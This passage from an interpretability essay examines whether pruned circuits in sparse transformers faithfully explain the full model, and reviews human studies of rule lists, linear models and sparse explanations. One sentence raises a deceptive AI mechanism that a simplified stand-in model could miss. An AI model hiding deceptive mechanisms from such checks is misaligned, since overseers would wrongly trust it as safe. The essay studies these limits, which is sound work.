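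Drori then turned the first task into nonsense by making "is" the right answer after a male name and "when" the right answer after a female name. The model had no reason to learn this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few for something the model does not do.

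Pruning can create behaviour that the full model lacks, because it can remove nodes that cancel out the effects of others. Suppose four nodes add +5, −5, +1 and −1 to a model's preference for "is" after a male name. The total is 0, so the full model has no preference. If pruning keeps only the first node, the total is +5 and the circuit strongly predicts "is". A real model has thousands of nodes, so the search can choose from an enormous number of combinations.

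The circuits for the ordinary tasks also differed from the full model. In one pronoun circuit, the relevant attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, whereas in the full model it attended mostly to the name. The circuit worked anyway because it kept only nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence still picked up the name. Someone who studied only the circuit would not learn how the full model finds the name.

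Other nodes played different roles after pruning. One node in a circuit for the two-name task was negative for female names, but in the full model it was positive for male names. At the end of the sentence, another node in a circuit for that task indicated the sex of the first person named, but in the full model its value there did not depend on that person's name. In the punctuation task, one node in the circuit detected questions, but it did not do so in the full model.

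### Two names that always differ

Drori's last experiment closely resembles the example of full-time work and insurance. For the two-name task, all the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name. A circuit can get every answer right on these sentences by matching the gender of the first name, as the task requires, or by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. The two strategies give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

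Drori pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. On sentences with two names of the same sex, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second strategy. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. They had matched the full model during pruning by using the wrong name.

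One important limit of the results is that Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero (zero ablation), while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values (mean ablation). Drori had switched to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. Those circuits would have had around 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun.

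Second, the experiments show a fault in the pruning, not in sparse training. A sparse model may still be easier to understand than a dense one if researchers find a better way to isolate its circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim do not choose a circuit, so their finding that more weights are interpretable in sparse models does not depend on this kind of pruning.

Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful. They argue that mean ablation is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because unusual internal values should harm performance much more often than they help. The nonsense circuit shows that a search can find values that help, at least with zero ablation. Gao and colleagues also check that the full model does badly without the circuit, which rules out irrelevant circuits. However, a node can be necessary in the full model and still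 play a different role there than it does in the circuit.

### Tests on shifted inputs

The simplest remedy is to compare the explanation and the model on inputs where the usual correlations do not hold. Such inputs include Drori's sentences with two names of the same sex and the long nested lists that Gao and colleagues used to confirm that a model averages its count of open brackets.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) applies such tests to simplified versions of transformers. One simplification keeps only the main directions in the vectors used to compute attention. The simplified models matched the originals closely on familiar kinds of input but less closely on new kinds, including code in programming languages absent from the training data. Often the original handled the new inputs better, so an analyst who trusted the simplified version would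 have underestimated what the original could do.

It is hard to choose which shift to test. An analyst who suspects that the bank's surrogate confuses work with insurance can test for that, but the surrogate may also confuse two features that nobody thought to separate. Passing one test is weak evidence that the surrogate would hold up under other kinds of shift. A black box may also behave erratically on strange inputs, and a surrogate that fails to copy this behavior may still describe ordinary decisions well.

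### Interventions on internal states

Researchers can also change a value inside the model and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Gao and colleagues used this method to test their claim that the query in the string-closing circuit is effectively constant. Replacing the query with a constant throughout the training text raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing it. The constant preserved about 82% of the query's effect on loss, which supports the claim as a close approximation.

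Another common test, activation patching, copies a node's value from one text into another. The two texts might differ only in whether a variable starts as a set or a string. If copying one node's value changes the model's answer, that node carries information about the variable's type. But the test misses anything the two texts have in common. In one task Gao and colleagues studied, both texts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. In their early experiments, circuits did well on this test much more easily, but they found the results unsatisfying on inspection.

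Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It has two requirements:

1. If the explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, swapping them should not affect performance.
2. If the explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes elsewhere in the training text should not affect performance.

Mean ablation checks only a weak form of the second requirement, because it tries one replacement value instead of all of them. Gao and colleagues found the full version much harder to satisfy. Their circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. They consider some variant of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence in a circuit, while Drori thinks it may be too strict.

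Interventions on the words of a text, such as J-Miner's deletion test, are easier because they do not require changing internal values.

Researchers can also use interventions to compare a model with a simpler stand-in. Gao and colleagues, for example, made a change in a sparse model and transferred it across a bridge into a dense one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests testing whether the two models' mechanisms agree, and training the stand-in so that they do. It also asks whether finding no circuit for deception in a stand-in would show that the original is safe. Testing the stand-in's features cannot settle this, because the original may contain a mechanism that the stand-in lacks.

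### Better ways to remove nodes

The result of an ablation test can depend heavily on what replaces the removed nodes. The forum post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* lists six ways such experiments often differ and examines how those differences affect the scores of published circuits. A high score from one procedure is therefore weak evidence if other reasonable procedures give low scores.

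*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found such a difference in image transformers made sparse by removing weights after training. When nodes outside the circuit took their average values, the circuits for recognising particular kinds of object were slightly larger in the sparse models than in the original dense one, at the same fidelity. When those nodes instead took their values from other images, the circuits were still slightly larger in one model with 70% of its weights removed, but there was no clear difference in a model with 90% removed. These models were not sparse from early in training, so the result does not contradict the smaller circuits that Gao and colleagues found.

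Transformers rescale their internal values to a standard size before producing an output. Pruning leaves few nodes and smaller values, so rescaling magnifies the remaining signal. A circuit can then look sufficient even though it supplies only a small part of the full model's signal. Drori prevented this by reusing the full model's scaling factors, which made the circuits much larger at the same loss. On sentences with two names of the same sex, the circuits then did better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so this change alone does not make circuits faithful.

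In a reply to Drori, a researcher who had seen similar problems in other pruned models proposed removing random or adversarial sets of nodes. The adversarial version works like this:

1. The pruning algorithm chooses the nodes to keep.
2. A second algorithm, the adversary, decides which of the other nodes to remove and which to leave on, so as to make the loss as high as possible.
3. The pruning algorithm adjusts its choice until the circuit works despite the adversary.

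In the four-node example, pruning kept only the node that adds +5. The adversary can defeat this circuit by leaving the −5 node on, which brings the total back to 0. A circuit that really performs the task should work whether the other nodes are on or off. Random removal is a weaker version of this test because it leaves the −5 node on only some of the time.

If the adversary can choose a different set of nodes for every text, it can exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit, so the researcher's group makes it use the same set for a whole batch of texts. The method is slower because it adds a second search to every round of pruning.

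Drori recommends first agreeing on a good measure of faithfulness, then changing the pruning to satisfy it, and finally rechecking whether sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The first step is difficult. Drori measured what share of a model's 20 most important nodes appeared in each circuit, and every circuit scored badly. But many of the missing nodes were active on almost all text and seemed only to keep the model's internal values in their normal range, so it was unclear whether a faithful explanation should include them.

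## Do people understand sparse models and short rules?

A faithful explanation is useless to someone who misreads it. Every method described so far assumes that a smaller model is easier to understand, but size is only a stand-in for what readers can do with a model. Take the loan rule list, which refuses anyone with a missed payment, then approves low debts, then approves a long-held job. A study could test whether a reader can:

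- work out the list's answer for a given applicant
- say what would change that answer
- notice when the answer is a mistake

People can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a clerk might apply the list correctly and still refuse a loan to someone who had always paid on time, because the bank had recorded a missed payment by mistake.

### Working out the answer by hand

Small models help most clearly with the first task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in all estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight. The two-feature version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each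 bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Both versions gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the model looked to them.

Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. People who saw the two-feature formula guessed better than people who saw no formula, while those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worse. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

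Rules also take longer to use as they grow. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, wrote rule sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They varied the rules in several ways and measured how long people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the rules | Medical version | Food version |
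|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more term in each line's output | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Concepts written out in full instead of named | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

Extra lines and terms had statistically significant effects in only one of the two versions, and repetition had none in either. New concepts slowed people down the most. For example, a bank could define "reliable" as "no missed payment and low debts" and use that word in its rules. This makes the rules look tidier, but participants were faster when the rules spelled out such combinations each time. Counting rules and conditions would not capture this difference.

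None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably spent longer on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people they recruited. The results therefore apply to people who could already use such rules, and longer rules might cause more errors among everyone else.

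### Saying what would change the answer

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change, which is harder to work out than the decision itself. In the experiments on length, Lage and colleagues found that people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether changing one fact would affect the result than to work out the result from the rules. Their odds of being right were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. If 95% of people could work out the result, only about 80% could correctly say whether a change mattered, and half would get that yes-or-no question right by guessing. This is probably because people have to apply the rules twice and compare the results.

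The form of the rules matters too. Bastani and colleagues tested 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning on two descriptions of their diabetes forest: a tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list. One question was which patients a stop-smoking programme should target to reduce diabetes risk. To answer it, students had to find the group for whom smoking changes the prediction. Across five questions, the students were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02).

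The largest reported gap between the rule list and the tree came from a question about which parts of the model applied to a certain group of patients. For the rule list, 65% of students recognized that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. On the corresponding question about the tree, 91% were right. To compare the first rule of the list with the sixth, a reader also has to think about the four in between.

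This is good evidence that a short list can be harder to use than a larger tree, but the two differed in more than format. They came from different algorithms, contained different rules and needed slightly different questions. In a second test, on the pole-balancing program, the students did about equally well with a 15-node tree and a rule set.

Bastani and colleagues also checked whether the correct answers about each description were true of the forest itself, which they could do for four of the five questions. The tree's answers matched the forest on all four and the rule list's on three, so a student who understood the list perfectly would still have been wrong about the forest on one of them.

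Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec had already found a similar difficulty with rule lists in *Interpretable decision sets* (2016). According to Lage and colleagues' summary, people described the boundaries between classes faster and more accurately with rule sets than with rule lists. Repeated conditions barely slowed people down in the alien experiments, so repeating them is probably worthwhile if it lets people read each rule separately.

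### Noticing mistakes

The results are less encouraging when people have to catch a model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in their study. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone and did not account for the odd layout, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than people who did not. Both groups would have done better on this kind of apartment without a model.

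On ordinary apartments, people made better estimates with a model than without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. People who saw the simple formula said in the first experiment that they had more confidence in it, but they did not follow it more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed those.

The formula may have distracted people from the apartment. Alternatively, they had just guessed the model's prediction, and a good guess may have put a high number in their minds. People who could not see the formula often guessed too low because they assumed the model would account for the strange layout, and this mistake may have helped them correct the model's high prediction.

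The later experiments help separate these explanations. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's prediction, but people who saw the formula still corrected the error less. The difference disappeared when participants saw a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. This supports the idea that the formula drew attention away from the case.

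As remedies, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own judgement first, and hiding the formula until they request it. The experiments tested members of the public with one kind of model, and a loan officer with a rule list might do better. But a bank can't assume that its staff will catch a model's errors just because they can read the model.

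### Longer rules that people find more convincing

Short statements are not always easy to use. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) illustrates this with the cartoonist Randall Munroe's directions to take every left turn except onto a prime-numbered highway or a street named after a president. The paper also distinguishes comprehensibility, how accurately people can apply a model, from plausibility, how readily they accept it.

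In their main example, Fürnkranz and colleagues compare two rule lists that each identify all 3,916 poisonous mushrooms in a standard dataset without mislabelling an edible one. The first has 11 rules with 13 conditions, and most of its rules use a single fact, such as a foul smell. The second has seven rules with 35 conditions, and its first rule combines the veil colour, gill spacing, lack of bruising, number of rings and stalk texture. The first list is easier to apply, but they find the second more convincing because it gives a fuller picture of a poisonous mushroom.

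In one experiment, paid online workers compared pairs of rules about mushrooms, traffic accidents, films and the quality of life in cities, and rated on a five-point scale which rule seemed more plausible. The two rules in a pair usually covered about the same number of cases but differed in length. Across this experiment and four related ones, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgements. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they had a weak preference for longer ones.

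This is a fair objection to using length to measure how acceptable an explanation is, but it is weaker evidence about understanding, because the instructions told participants that they did not need to check whether the rules were correct. The researchers had also chosen topics in which most people could not reliably judge whether a rule was correct. A longer rule may have seemed better because it contained more familiar details. If a bank lengthened its explanations to make them more convincing, applicants might accept wrong ones more easily.

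Extra conditions can still be useful to an expert. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite earlier work in which doctors found rules more plausible when they came with supporting facts the rules did not need. A builder could keep the rule short and show such facts beside it, so readers can tell which conditions decide the outcome.

User ratings have a similar limit. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* presents predictions of radiotherapy risk for breast-cancer patients as raw rules, a radar chart and a list of factors with percentages, and asks users to rate how useful and interpretable each format seems. Ratings can help a hospital choose a format, but they do not show whether patients draw the right conclusions from it. In the alien experiments, people gave better ratings to rules they could use quickly, though they also earned more per hour with those rules.

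### Few features for one decision

Another objection is that most people never need to understand the whole model. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and that reason may be short even if the model is not. Sun, Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2024) measure how short such reasons are with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*.

The SEV compares the applicant with a reference, such as a typical approved applicant. It has two main versions:

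- SEV⁻ starts with the refused applicant and counts the fewest features that must change to the reference's values for the model to approve.
- SEV⁺ starts with the reference and counts the fewest features that must change to the applicant's values for the model to refuse.

Suppose a bank gives 2 points for renting, 3 for a loan above $10,000 and 2 for having no degree, and refuses anyone with 3 points or more. The reference has a mortgage, a smaller loan and a degree, so it scores 0. An applicant who rents, wants a large loan and has no degree scores 7. A large loan alone would get the reference refused, so SEV⁺ is 1. But no single change brings the applicant below 3 points. She could ask for a smaller loan and get either a mortgage or a degree, so SEV⁻ is 2.

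Sun and colleagues found low values in many ordinary models. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a neural network had an average SEV⁻ of 1.58 and an average SEV⁺ of 1.04. They then trained models to have low values by adding a penalty, much as tree regularization adds a penalty for long trees. Here are their results for linear classifiers that predict income:

| Training method | Weights equal to zero | Average SEV⁺ |
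|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| Penalty on SEV⁺ | 0% | 1.00 |

The last model used every feature, but one feature was always enough to explain a decision in this sense. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can give sparse explanations without being sparse overall, and that aiming for overall sparsity may be unnecessarily restrictive.

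The conclusion is correct for SEV as they define it, but a low SEV⁺ can be less helpful than it sounds. Suppose the bank in the example starts refusing anyone with 2 points. Any one of the three facts is now enough for the bank to refuse the reference, so SEV⁺ is still 1. But the applicant has to change all three to get a loan, so her SEV⁻ rises to 3. Training for a low SEV⁺ can have this effect because moving the reference closer to the cut-off is one way to lower SEV⁺.

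Some features are also impossible or inappropriate to change. When Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from explanations on the COMPAS data, 34% of the people whom a linear model labelled high-risk had no explanation, because changing all the other features did not alter the prediction. Special training reduced this share to about 3%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

The choice of reference matters as well. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, give the example of a 21-year-old who is told she would have got a loan with 15 years of credit history instead of three. This explanation uses only one feature, but she would have had to start borrowing at the age of six. They therefore use several references, each typical of a different group of approved people, and compare each applicant with the nearest. Experts can check these references in advance. In one example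 from the FICO data, different versions of the method changed between one and three features for the same applicant. The shortest explanation was to raise the share of accounts with no late payments from 90% to 100%, which doesn't help much if the applicant can't undo a late payment.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor has to judge how the model treats everyone, including people who have not applied yet. If a bank gives each refused applicant one true reason, those reasons may together involve all 20 features, and they don't show how the features combine. An auditor who read every reason might still miss a combination that no applicant has had. Sun and colleagues accept that overall sparsity is relevant in many situations, and argue only that it matters less to the person affected by a decision.

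A global description also makes it easier to compare models. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from forests trained on patients of two healthcare providers, and found that the providers recorded the same condition differently. One gave 30% of its patients a code for unspecified high cholesterol and only 2% a code for a mixed form, while the other used the two codes about equally often. A model that relied on the first code could therefore work badly for the second provider, and this would be hard to discover from an explanation of the prediction for one patient.

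The apartment experiments are weaker evidence against this use of readable models than they seem. The participants had to estimate one price after another, and the formula distracted them from unusual apartments. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the same formula to design the test. They could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so they knew it would misprice an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. That weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.
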